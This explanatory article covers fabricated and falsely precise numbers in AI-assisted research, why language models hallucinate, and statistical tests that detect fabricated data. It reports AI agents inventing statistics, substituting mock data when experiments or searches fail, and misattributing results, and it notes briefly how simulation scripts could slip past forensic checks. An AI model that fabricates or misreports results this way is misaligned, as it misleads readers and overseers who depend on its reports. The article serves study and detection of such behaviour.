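# False Precision and Fabricated Results in AI-Assisted Research

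## What a number in a research paper claims, and how it can be false

In AI-assisted research, a language model does part or all of the work behind a scientific paper, such as writing the analysis code, running the experiments and drafting the text. Some of the numbers in these papers are false. Some of these false numbers come from no experiment, and others come from a real experiment that differs from the one the text describes. Researchers have measured the problem mainly since 2025, and mainly in computational fields, because there they can compare a finished paper with the code and files the work produced.

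A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making one prediction after another. An AI research agent is a language model with tools for running code and reading and writing files. It looks at the result of each step and chooses the next, until it has done an experiment and written it up. An AI scientist system is software that uses one or more agents to turn an idea into a finished paper with little or no human help. An early example, the AI Scientist, appeared in 2024 and produces complete manuscripts with experiments and figures. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication* that anyone can question a human analyst about a report, but readers of an agent's report often never see the code, logs or intermediate files.

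### From raw data to a printed sentence

Suppose an agent builds an image classifier and tests it on 200 photographs. The raw data are 200 lines in a file, each with one photograph's correct label and the label the classifier gave it. A script counts the lines where the two labels agree, finds 175, divides by 200, and writes 0.875 to a result file as "test_accuracy". The agent then opens the result file and writes, "Our method reaches 87.5% accuracy on the test set."

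A reader of that sentence assumes that the 200 photographs came from the dataset the paper names and that the classifier had not seen them in training. The reader also assumes that the code runs the method as the paper describes it, that "accuracy" means the share of right answers, and that the value in the result file belongs to this method, not to the simpler baseline that the paper compares it with. Most readers will suppose that 87.5% is a typical result, not the best of thirty attempts. A numerical claim consists of a value and whatever the sentence or table says it measures, so the claim can be false even when the value is correct.

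A research run's artifacts are the code, data, result files and logs it leaves behind. A number's provenance is the recorded path from the raw data through a computation to the printed number. A reader who has the artifacts can trace a number back by finding its entry in the result file, finding the script that wrote it, and running that script again. With only the paper, the reader can at most notice that two of its numbers disagree.

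A number can be changed by accident even at the last step, when it is copied from a file into a sentence. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) give the example of an agent that is revising a paper for the third time. While rewording a paragraph about the results, it writes 84.8% for an accuracy that is 81.8% in the data. "No one changed it on purpose," they write, and a later table in the paper still has the right value.

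Some systems record the source of each number as they write. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes one in which the writing agent tags each sentence that contains a number with the line of the experiment log it relies on. A program then compares that number with the one in the log and accepts a difference of up to 5%. Across 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers passed, and most of the 12 failures were harmless, such as the "80GB" in the name of a piece of hardware. But a 5% tolerance is wide enough to accept 84.8 in the paper when the log has 81.8.

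Alfaqeeh and colleagues had people look for the source of individual numbers in agents' files. They take "not found" to mean only that the source is absent from the files. The agent may still have computed the value without saving it, or copied it from an earlier publication.

### Five ways to be false

The 87.5% in the example could be false in any of these ways:

- An invented number is a value that no measurement or real computation produced. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, describe a paper with a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5%, for which the script had started from a fixed 0.85 and added random noise instead of counting successes.
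- A misattributed number is a value that an agent really computed but reports for the wrong experiment, metric or run. In one of the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined, the proposed method has a score of 0.9992, which in the agent's files is the score of the baseline.
- A misdescribed experiment yields a real result, but by a procedure or on data other than those in the paper. One paper gives 400 epochs (passes through the training data) where the logs record 320.
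- Selective reporting means running many trials and presenting the best one without saying so. A classifier with a true accuracy of 82.5%, tested on twenty fresh sets of 200 photographs, will typically score about 87.5% on its best set.
- False precision means giving a figure with more digits or more certainty than the evidence supports, as in "87.50%" for 175 right answers out of 200.

Some false numbers are hard to classify. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also found a reported "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 whose only match in the agent's files was a log line showing that some step took 1.57 seconds. They class it as a value from the wrong source, but it could equally be an invented number that happened to match the timing.

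None of the five implies an intention to deceive. A typo or a result file with badly named entries can cause a number to be misattributed. One conference submission that Chen and colleagues checked reported an improvement on real datasets, but its code included a comment that the script was creating synthetic data for demonstration. Whatever caused the mismatch, anyone who opened the code could see it. Models write figures they do not have in large part because of how they learn.

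Chen and colleagues use "fabrication" to mean any discrepancy between what a paper describes and what its code does, or between the results in the paper and the results of running the code. Here the term doesn't imply dishonesty, as it usually would. They classify discrepancies by whether they arise in the input data, the experimental procedure or the reported result. If a number has discrepancies at several stages, they use the label for the earliest stage. By this definition, the 84.8 in the revised paragraph is a fabrication, even though it began as a copying error.

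### Digits the test cannot support

False precision is the mildest of the five, and the only one that a reader can often detect from the paper alone. It takes a little arithmetic. The 200 photographs are a sample from all the photographs the classifier might meet, and another 200 would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one such sample to the next. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

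standard error = √( s × (1 − s) / n ),

where s is the score and n the number of questions. With s = 0.875 and n = 200 this comes to about 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives the usual 95% range, here roughly 83% to 92%. If someone repeated the whole test many times on fresh photographs and worked out the range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the classifier's true accuracy.

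The formula is an approximation, and it fails on small tests. If a model gets 20 questions out of 20 right, the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about its accuracy. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) ran simulations with a known true accuracy and found that, with 100 questions, the 95% ranges contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend, among other methods, the Wilson interval, which works properly near 0% and 100%. For 20 out of 20, it runs from about 84% to 100%. For 175 out of 200, it runs from about 82% to 91%, so the choice of formula hardly matters in the running example.

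How many digits, then, should the paper print? Clymo (2019), in *How many of the digits in a mean of 12.3456789012*, used simulated samples to see at which decimal place the digits turn into noise. The resulting rule is that the last meaningful digit of an average stands in the same decimal place as the first or, at most, the second digit of its standard error. With a standard error of 2.3 that allows 88% or 87.5%. It never allows 87.50%. (On 200 photographs the second decimal could not have been anything but zero, since each photograph is worth half a point.)

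Research papers often report more digits than such rules allow. Cole (2015), a statistical reviewer for medical journals, complains in *Too many digits* that excess digits swamp the reader, and Cole's guidelines call for whole numbers for most percentages above 10. In *Missing the point*, Barnett (2018) applied those guidelines to 43,119 percentages in the abstracts of journal articles from 2017 and found that 33% of the percentages had too many decimals. Barnett adds that other errors, such as computing a number from the wrong data, are far worse.

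Extra digits can also help to identify a run, even when they carry no information about the classifier. A result of 0.8749 is much easier to find in a directory of result files than 0.9, which would match hundreds of unrelated entries. Alfaqeeh and colleagues left one-digit values out of their checks for this reason. Miller suggests a sensible compromise, which is to print the number of questions and the standard error beside the score, as in 87.5% (2.3%), n = 200.

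False precision does more harm when a paper compares two scores. Suppose the baseline got 170 of 200 photographs right (85.0%) and the new method got 175 right (87.5%). Many papers would print the new method's score in bold. But if the two methods were tested on separate sets of 200 photographs, the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points, and the 95% range for the 2.5-point lead runs from about −4 to +9 points. Testing both on the same photographs usually narrows the range, because both methods tend to get the same hard cases wrong. If a paper gives only "87.50% against 85.00%", the reader can't tell whether the lead could be due to chance.

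An error bar accounts only for chance variation in the sample. Clymo warns that bias and mistakes often matter more. The invented success rate of 85.5% was also reported with an error bar.

### Why most papers can contain an error when few numbers do

Studies of false numbers report two kinds of rate, and the two can look as if they came from different worlds. The claim-level rate is the share of numbers that are false. The paper-level rate is the share of papers that contain at least one false number. Nguyen and Bagci drew a random sample of 300 numbers that AI agents had added or changed while revising papers, and about 4% were wrong. Take that as the chance that any given number is false, and suppose that a paper has 50 numbers and that errors strike independently. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.96 multiplied by itself 50 times, which is about 0.13. So 87% of papers would contain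 at least one false number. In general, with a claim-level rate p and n numbers per paper, the paper-level rate is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Long papers therefore look worse than short ones even when their authors are equally careful. The same is true of papers written by people. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, used a program to recompute more than 250,000 p-values, the figures that accompany tests of statistical significance. Half of the papers had at least one p-value that did not fit the other statistics printed with it. *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses* reports that 9.7% of the p-values across the whole sample were inconsistent. At that rate, about half of papers with seven independent p-values would contain at least one inconsistency.

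The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they tend to cluster. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) checked the references in 50 survey papers on AI and judged 13 of them fabricated. If those 13 had been scattered at random, they would have appeared in eleven or twelve papers, but they appeared in only four, and one paper had seven. False results cluster because one script that makes up its output corrupts every number in the table it feeds. In the papers that Chen and colleagues checked from one AI research agent, more than half of the numbers were false by their definition, yet half of the papers had no false numbers. A reader who has only one of these rates therefore can't work out the other without knowing how many numbers each paper had and how the errors were spread across papers.

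### How far to trust a checker

All such rates depend on the person or program that did the checking. Checkers can raise false alarms or miss what they are looking for. A checker's precision is the share of its positive verdicts that are right, and its recall is the share of the cases it looks for that it finds. Nguyen and Bagci's program recomputes numbers from the raw data. They tested it on 13 numbers that two separate AI audits had both judged wrong and 193 that both had judged correct. It flagged 12 of the 13, a recall of 92%. It also flagged 24 of the 193 correct numbers, so only 12 of its 36 flags were right, a precision of 33%. Precision was low even though the program cleared about seven out of eight correct numbers, because there were about fifteen times as many correct numbers as wrong ones.

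The share of numbers that are false equals the share a checker flags, multiplied by the checker's precision and divided by its recall. Often only the precision is known. Chen and colleagues had human experts review 144 of the fabrications their checker reported, and the experts confirmed 142, a precision of 98.6%. Nobody searched the same papers for false numbers the checker had missed, because that would have taken far too long. The checker's recall is therefore unknown, and the rates it yields are closer to a minimum than to an estimate.

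The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built certifies numbers it can trace to the right source, so a positive verdict counts in the paper's favor. Human annotators agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications. But it certified only about a third of the traceable numbers. In a sample held back for testing, 19 of the 31 numbers it declined to certify had a proper source, so treating uncertified numbers as false would have been wrong more often than right there.

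## Why language models write exact figures they do not have

A language model can invent a number without running any code. It writes by predicting what comes next, and in scientific papers a figure nearly always follows the words "patients in the treatment group improved by an average of". A model that has learned to imitate papers will therefore tend to supply a figure there, with the usual number of decimal places, whether or not it learned the right one.

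In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Researchers call such confident, plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave a fuller version of the explanation in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Three of the four authors have worked at OpenAI. The paper first covers pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and then the tests that developers use to compare finished models.

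### Facts that follow no pattern

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows rules that recur throughout the training data. No rule determines a person's birthday, so a model has no way to work out one that is missing from the data. It will get Einstein's right because his appears so often.

An effect size measures how much difference a treatment made. Suppose an obscure trial found an effect size of 0.37, and any of the 100 values from 0.01 to 1.00 would have been plausible. If the trial is missing from the training data, a model has no basis for choosing 0.37 over 0.41, and if it spreads its guesses evenly across those values, it will be wrong 99 times in 100.

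Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem by comparing writing with an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid and false ones. A language model gives every statement a probability, so it can double as a sorter: call a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Then test the sorter on a mixture that is half true statements and half false ones picked at random. The theorem says that

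error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, as the gap between the share of its output that lies above the cutoff and the share of real text that does.

In the trial example, the model gives each of the 100 values a probability of 1/100, just below the cutoff of 1/99, so it sorts every value as false. This is wrong only for the true half of the mixture, so the error rate in sorting is 1/2. No value lies above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate in writing of at least 1 − 1/99, or about 99%, the same as the direct count.

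Alan Turing devised a method that can be used to estimate how many facts are missing from training data by counting those that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday statements in the data concern a birthday that appears nowhere else, then about 20% of any further birthday statements will concern people whose birthdays are not in the data at all. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, apart from corrections that are small when there is plenty of data and there are many possible wrong answers. The model may well memorize a birthday it has seen once, but the argument uses these birthdays to estimate how many others are missing.

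Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations. Hallucination rose from about zero, roughly in a straight line, as the share of one-off facts grew. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, reduced the hallucination rate, in some cases by half. It also made the models worse calibrated. This fits the theorem, in which greater miscalibration (a larger δ) lowers the minimum hallucination rate.

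The numbers in scientific papers probably vary a lot in how often they are repeated. The main result of a famous trial appears in its abstract, in the press and in later papers that cite it, while a standard deviation from its third table may appear nowhere else. But repetition doesn't guarantee that a model will recall something accurately. Kalai and colleagues note that references to publications are usually repeated many times, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. They suggest that a neural network may be a worse place to keep a list of titles than a database.

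The theorem also assumes that the training data contain no errors, and the version about one-off facts assumes that every possible answer is equally likely. Real effect sizes cluster, so a model that has learned which values are common would guess right somewhat more often than once in 100. Errors in the training data would make it guess right less often.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, a statement counts as true only if it belongs to the body of documents the training data come from. By that definition, an agent that correctly reported a new result would be hallucinating, because no document contains the result yet. The 2026 theorem avoids this problem by starting from a set of errors, which can be defined in any way. But its floor applies to facts that a model has to recall, and is of little relevance to numbers that an agent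 computes for itself.

The error floor also does not apply to every possible model. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it imitates human writing very poorly, and pretraining rewards good imitation. After pretraining, developers could in principle teach a model to hold back answers it is unsure of, and they try to do so.

### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train a model further and compare versions of it on standard tests. Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a blank. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and a blank earns 0, so guessing scores higher on average even if p is only 1%.

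Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points. A guess earns p − (1 − p)L on average. A test designer who wants guessing to pay only above some level of confidence t can set L = t/(1 − t). Guessing then beats a blank when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0. The two terms in pt cancel, which leaves p > t.

If t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Suppose the model is asked for the effect size in the obscure trial, and its best guess, 0.37, has a 30% chance of being right. Under ordinary grading, the guess is worth 0.3 points on average, so the model should make it. With the penalty, the guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so the model should leave the answer blank. If the guess had an 80% chance of being right, it would be worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, and the model should make it.

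Ordinary grading also favors exactness. If the answer sheet says "0.37", a grader will usually give no credit for "somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5", even though the range may be a much safer answer. Kalai and colleagues compare this with students who bluff in an exam by writing "September 30" when they could honestly say only "sometime in autumn".

In the 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench's grading scale could rank "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. They also ran two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but subtracting one point for each wrong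 answer would give scores per 100 questions of about −56 for o4-mini and −5 for GPT-5-mini.

GPT-5-mini was also no less knowledgeable than o4-mini. When both models were instructed to make their best guess every time, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

### Invented statistics in research reports

A quiz shows the incentive clearly, but deep research agents are closer to scientific work. These systems search the web in many steps and then write a long report with citations, much like a literature review or a market study. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2025), by a team at the electronics company Oppo, studied about 1,000 such reports.

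The FINDER benchmark consists of 100 research tasks from an existing benchmark, which seven experts rewrote to be more demanding, and 419 checklist items that good reports should satisfy. Five language models read records of the agents' work and proposed labels for the failures in the reports. The FINDER team merged these labels into 14 types, with human experts checking samples along the way.

The most common type of failure, at 18.95%, was what the team calls "strategic content fabrication", meaning plausible but unfounded methods, data or case stories that imitate scholarly work. Failing to gather enough outside information was second, at 16.30%.

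Zhang and colleagues take their example of invented content from an essay that Kimi K2, a Chinese model, wrote about three investors, including Duan Yongping. According to the essay, Duan's family fund earned an audited annual return of 30.2% between 2003 and 2023, which would have turned each dollar into almost $200. Duan is a private investor, and such detailed performance figures are generally not public. Kimi K2 also wrote that Duan built up a $60 million stake in Apple within six weeks, and it gave the assumptions behind the purchase, such as 350 million wealthy Chinese people each spending $1,000 on a smartphone every 30 months. The team calls the return "likely fabricated". That judgment is fair, although they showed only that the model had no evident source for the figure, not that the figure is false. A vaguer claim of excellent returns would have been easier to defend but probably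 less persuasive.

The wording of the task may have encouraged the invention. The original benchmark question was about the three investors' philosophies, but the rewritten task required "authoritative empirical data support". Another rewritten task, about why people accept misinformation, requires a research paper of at least 6,000 words with methodology and results sections, although it includes no study to report. An agent can meet such a requirement honestly by reviewing published results, but it can also invent the results. The benchmark may therefore lead to more invention than ordinary use would, although people who ask an AI system for a scientific paper make much the same demands.

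The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts*, a news report on the study, says that nearly 20% of errors stem from invented content. The exact figure, 18.95%, is a share of failures and covers invented references and anecdotes as well as numbers. It can't be used to calculate how often claims or papers contain invented content.

The classification also has weaknesses. Human experts and a language model agreed well about the failures in reports from two of the agents, with scores of 0.82 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But in a sample failure analysis in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro classifies a report's account of events in July 2025 as invented, calling them "entirely false future events", even though the study came out in December 2025. The events may still be false, but the coding model was evidently working without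 the correct date, which can lead a model to misclassify recent facts as inventions.

### What search tools fix and what they leave

An agent that can search can look up facts missing from its model's training data, such as the obscure trial's effect size, if they are online. But many of the reports in the FINDER study contained invented content even though the agents that wrote them could search.

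Agents sometimes make up content when a search fails. One task called for a review of 20 years of research on corrosion inhibitors for steel, using statistics from publication databases. Perplexity's agent planned 13 sub-goals and 11 chapters, then could not get into the databases. It kept to the plan and filled the chapters with made-up content. Agents that run experiments sometimes substitute mock data in a similar way when an experiment fails. Kimi K2's 30.2% is a harder case, because no search will find a figure that nobody has published. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that however good search becomes, some of their quiz questions will have no available answer, and grading by accuracy will still reward a guess.

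An agent can also misuse a real number. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent had to estimate the market for the carbon contact strips through which Chinese metro trains draw current. It assumed that the trains need new strips about six times a year, a figure from a 2017 report on high-speed trains. The agent had found and cited a 2023 paper on strip wear in the Guangzhou metro but did not use it in its market model. This is a misattributed number, as described in the previous section, and it may be harder to spot than an invented one because it has a genuine source.

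Citations let readers check claims if the cited pages match the text. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each cited page supported the statement attached to it. OpenAI's o3 agent did best, with 66% of its citations supporting the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agent reached 57% and Perplexity's only 5%. These rates may be too low, because many publishers block automated readers and the checking software could not open some pages. These agents date from 2025, and current ones are probably better.

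When a person gives the model a paper to summarize, the input already contains the right figure. The argument about one-off facts no longer applies, because the model only has to copy the figure. Models make fewer errors when copying, but they still make some, as the agents that revised papers did in Nguyen and Bagci's study.

### Would different grading help?

To stop grading from rewarding guesses, Kalai and colleagues propose that the main tests penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. They call this an open rubric.

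They tested the idea on four models that were at or near the frontier in early 2026, along with a simple safeguard. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and declines to answer if it judges that its two answers disagree. For GPT-5, the safeguard cut accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But when each wrong answer lost a point, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models showed the same pattern. Stating the penalty in the question helped even without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and that of xAI's Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22.

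The models adjusted too little, though. With penalties of 3 or 9 points and no safeguard, all four scored below zero and would have done better to leave every question blank.

This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard, but weaker evidence that new grading would reduce invented figures in practice, because the experiment didn't train any model under the new rules. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely tell a model how sure it has to be. Someone who asks for a literature review, for example, is unlikely to specify a penalty for wrong figures.

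Some test makers have already changed their grading. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a knowledge test that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalize blanks. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero on a scale from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, omits questions that had become too easy and gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 67. The firm has also tightened a benchmark of legal work. A document with a material hallucination now gets no credit there even if it meets every other criterion, so an agent does better if it leaves out a doubtful figure.

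Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 mainly because of its knowledge. It gets 79% of the questions right, which means it gets about 12% wrong and declines, or only partly answers, the remaining 9%. So when it doesn't give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon give a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions they fail to get right, so current models can evidently learn to decline.

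A low rate of this kind doesn't show that a model knows much, since a model could reach 0% by declining every question. The third-lowest rate on the list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards. Declining a quiz question is also easier than leaving a gap in a report whose reader has asked for data, so rates in research writing could be considerably higher.

Measured hallucination rates can shift with the details of the test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that early copies of OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%. Later that afternoon the figure was 2%, and the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol had gone from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. It had reported the rates to a tenth of a percentage point, but the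 fixes changed them by two to three points.

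## A fake clinical dataset written by GPT-4 and the statistical tests for fabricated data

People can also ask a language model for false data outright. In 2023 the Italian researchers Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare tested how well that works by having GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, make up the results of a clinical trial. They published their paper in JAMA Ophthalmology that November, and statisticians soon found flaws in the dataset. The statisticians' methods need only a dataset or a published paper, so they remain useful when the code and logs behind a result are unavailable.

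### The eye surgery trial

Keratoconus thins the cornea, the clear front of the eye, and impairs vision. Surgeons can replace the full thickness of the cornea or only its front layers. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024) notes that a real 2010 trial with 77 participants found similar results from the two operations for up to two years. The Italian team told GPT-4 to produce data in which replacing only the front layers gave better results. The model had a tool for statistical analysis, and within minutes it produced records for 160 men and 140 women that supported the false conclusion.

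The journal Nature asked Jack Wilkinson, a biostatistician at the University of Manchester, and Wilkinson's colleague Zewen Lu to examine the dataset. They found three signs of fabrication:

- Many patients had names that did not fit their recorded sex.
- Too many ages ended in 7 or 8.
- The patients' vision before surgery had no correlation with their vision afterwards.

Wjst, who got the dataset from the Italian team, found more problems with a quick script and described them in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* Some patient IDs appeared twice. Surgeons had apparently done planned operations at weekends, and a suspicious number of patients were 17 years old. The main vision score had only five different values. The dataset also had no missing values, which Wjst calls impossible in real life. But researchers sometimes remove incomplete records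 before they share their data, so a lack of missing values is weaker evidence of fabrication than Wjst suggests.

In Hanson's *AI's data fakery is 'scary', but the problem is already huge* (2023), Taloni says that the team used one simple prompt and that a real fraudster could fix each flaw with further prompts. Wilkinson is less worried, having found every GPT dataset checked so far "pretty poor", and says most data fraud is committed by people with little skill, who would not know what to ask the model to fix.

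### Averages that cannot occur

One of the simplest tests, GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means), requires only a mean and the sample size. Nicholas Brown and James Heathers published it in 2017.

Suppose 28 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and a paper gives their average as 3.47. Their answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 97 gives 97/28 = 3.464, which rounds to 3.46, and a total of 98 gives exactly 3.50. No set of 28 answers can average 3.47, so something in the paper is wrong.

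GRIM works best on small samples. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 pairs of decimals can occur, so someone who picks the decimals at random has a 72% chance of choosing an impossible average. With 100 people or more, every average with two decimals is possible, so the test would have been useless on the average age of the 300 eye patients.

GRIM also works on the accuracy scores in computing papers. On a test of 200 photographs, accuracy can be 87.5% but not 87.3%.

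The test assumes that every data point is a whole number, that the reader knows how many there are, and that whoever wrote the paper rounded correctly. It gives a false alarm when one of these assumptions fails. If the 28 people each answered four questions and the paper averages all the answers, there are 112 whole numbers, and 389/112 does round to 3.47. Similarly, 87.3% could be the average of several runs.

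If a model writes an average such as "3.47" directly into the text, the number can easily fail GRIM. But if the model runs a script that simulates 28 answers and averages them, the result will pass, because the script calculates it the same way a researcher would from real answers.

### Recomputing p-values

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Papers often print it next to the figures it depends on, so a reader can recalculate it. Suppose a paper compares two groups of 15 people and reports t = 2.50 and p = 0.003, where t is the difference between the groups' averages divided by its standard error. For groups of this size, a t of 2.50 gives a p-value of about 0.019, so at least one of the printed figures must be wrong, unless the paper used an unusual test.

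A program called statcheck automates this. Nuijten and colleagues used it to survey psychology papers published long before chatbots could have written them. Inconsistent p-values were common even there, so finding one is poor evidence that someone invented the data. Some flags are false alarms, because a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, halves the p-value, and a correction for running many tests raises it. The program also misses results not reported in the standard format of psychology journals.

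P-values can also be used to check randomized trials. Participants are assigned to treatments at random, so any differences between the groups at the start, such as in age or sex, are due to chance. If researchers calculate a p-value for each of these differences across many trials, the values should be spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. Too many low values suggest that participants were not really assigned at random, while too many high values suggest that someone made the groups too similar.

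*Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* (2025) re-examines a survey of 167 trials of spine treatments. The survey combined the p-values in each trial into one and flagged the trial if the result was below 0.05 or above 0.95. Those limits would flag about one honest trial in ten by chance. A stricter limit gives fewer false alarms. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) describes an analysis of 5,087 trials that flagged about 1.6% of the unretracted ones.

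Simulated data can pass both checks. Standard statistical software will compute t and p from the same made-up patients, so the two will agree. If the script also assigns those patients to groups at random, the differences between the groups at the start will look like those in a real trial.

### First and last digits

The last digits of many measurements are close to random. Among 300 adults of widely varying ages, each last digit from 0 to 9 should appear about 30 times. Suppose that 7 and 8 appear 50 times each and the other eight digits 25 times each. The chi-square test adds up the squared differences from the expected count, each divided by that count:

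2 × (20² / 30) + 8 × (5² / 30) ≈ 33.3.

With ten equally likely digits, chance alone would produce a value this high only about once in 10,000 datasets. (These counts are made up, but the excess of 7s and 8s is the pattern that Wilkinson and Lu found.)

The test assumes that the measuring process doesn't favor certain digits, but it often does. Nurses who read blood pressure from a dial tend to round to the nearest 5 or 10, and a trial that recruits only people aged 18 to 25 will have no ages ending in 6 or 7. Both the rounding and the age limit would trigger false alarms.

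First digits follow a different rule. In many collections of numbers, such as the populations of towns, small first digits are much more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the probability that a number starts with the digit d as

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

This comes to 30.1% for a 1 and 4.6% for a 9. The law works when the numbers range over several powers of ten. It does not work for adult ages or for a table of accuracy scores between 80% and 95%, and Wjst says it does not apply to the eye data either. An examiner who used it on such data would wrongly find fraud in almost any honest dataset.

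Language models may produce numbers that come close to Benford's law by default. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found that the numbers in a large collection of training text follow the law closely. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers used all ten digits equally often. The models wrote too many small digits. Mistral-7B, for example, often used the digit 1 more than 12% of the time, when the correct share was 10%. The skew toward small digits was even stronger in the first wrong digit of an incorrect answer, where it was close to Benford's law.

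Shao and colleagues did not ask the models to make up data, and all six models are now old. But if the habit carries over to fabricated data and newer models, figures that a model writes directly might do fairly well on a first-digit test and badly on a last-digit test.

A script can avoid both problems by drawing values from a suitable random distribution and rounding them. GPT-4 had a tool for running code in 2023 and still produced too many 7s and 8s. Having the tool does not guarantee that the data will pass the tests, because the model also has to write a sensible simulation.

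### Correlations that are missing or too perfect

Measurements from the same person tend to be related. Tall people are usually heavier, and someone with high blood pressure in March will probably still have it in April. The correlation coefficient, r, measures the strength of a straight-line relationship on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means there is none. If a script generates each patient's vision before and after surgery independently, r will be close to 0. With 300 patients, it will fall between about −0.11 and 0.11 in 95% of such datasets.

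This test requires an examiner to know how strong the correlation should be, and experts can disagree about that. Wilkinson and Lu counted the missing correlation in the eye data as a sign of fabrication, but Wjst did not expect a high correlation there. A transplant replaces much of the tissue that was impairing the patient's vision, so Wjst may be right. The names and the weekend operations are stronger evidence of fabrication.

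It takes one line of code to add a correlation. If both measurements are on a standard scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

after = r × before + √(1 − r²) × noise

makes the second partly a copy of the first and partly fresh random variation. It is much harder to do this for dozens of variables at once, because every pair needs a realistic value.

Simulated measurements can also fit together too well. In Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua's *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (2026), a language model wrote code to simulate a short-circuit experiment, and the team compared the output with real measurements. Voltage divided by current should equal resistance. In the real data, the typical mismatch was about 0.006 ohms, because instruments are noisy. In the simulated data it was about 0.00000000000000005 ohms, which is just computer rounding error. The script had evidently calculated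 one quantity from the others instead of simulating separate instruments.

The team also gave the model the full experimental procedure, including the parts and the sensor, but the new data had other faults. All the simulated voltages were below 0.3 volts, so the data missed the range where the real circuit behaves unusually. Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models cannot generate valid data for truly new experiments, but a test on one circuit is far too little evidence for that. Adding realistic noise to the script would remove the most obvious sign of fabrication.

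### Combining many tests

Each of these tests can wrongly flag an honest dataset, so investigators often run many and look at the overall pattern. *Can AI learn to fake a clinical trial?* (Igiogbe, 2026) describes fabrication in a stroke-prevention trial that ran from 1989 to 1995 and enrolled 7,040 patients at 60 centers. A neurologist at one Dutch center used real patients' identities to create false records. At least 349 of the center's 438 listed participants had never taken part.

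In 2021, researchers went back to the trial's database and ran 838 statistical tests on each center. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, an honest center would fail about 42 of them, so the software combined the results into a single score. The fraudulent center had the second most unusual score of the 60. The most unusual score came from an honest center whose patients were exceptionally old and had complicated medical problems.

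The trial's own investigators had caught the fraud in 1993 by analyzing the center's blood samples. They found that every sample was a mixture of blood from just a few people. Someone who used a language model to fabricate a table of blood results would still need blood samples to pass this check. Computational research usually leaves no physical evidence of this kind.

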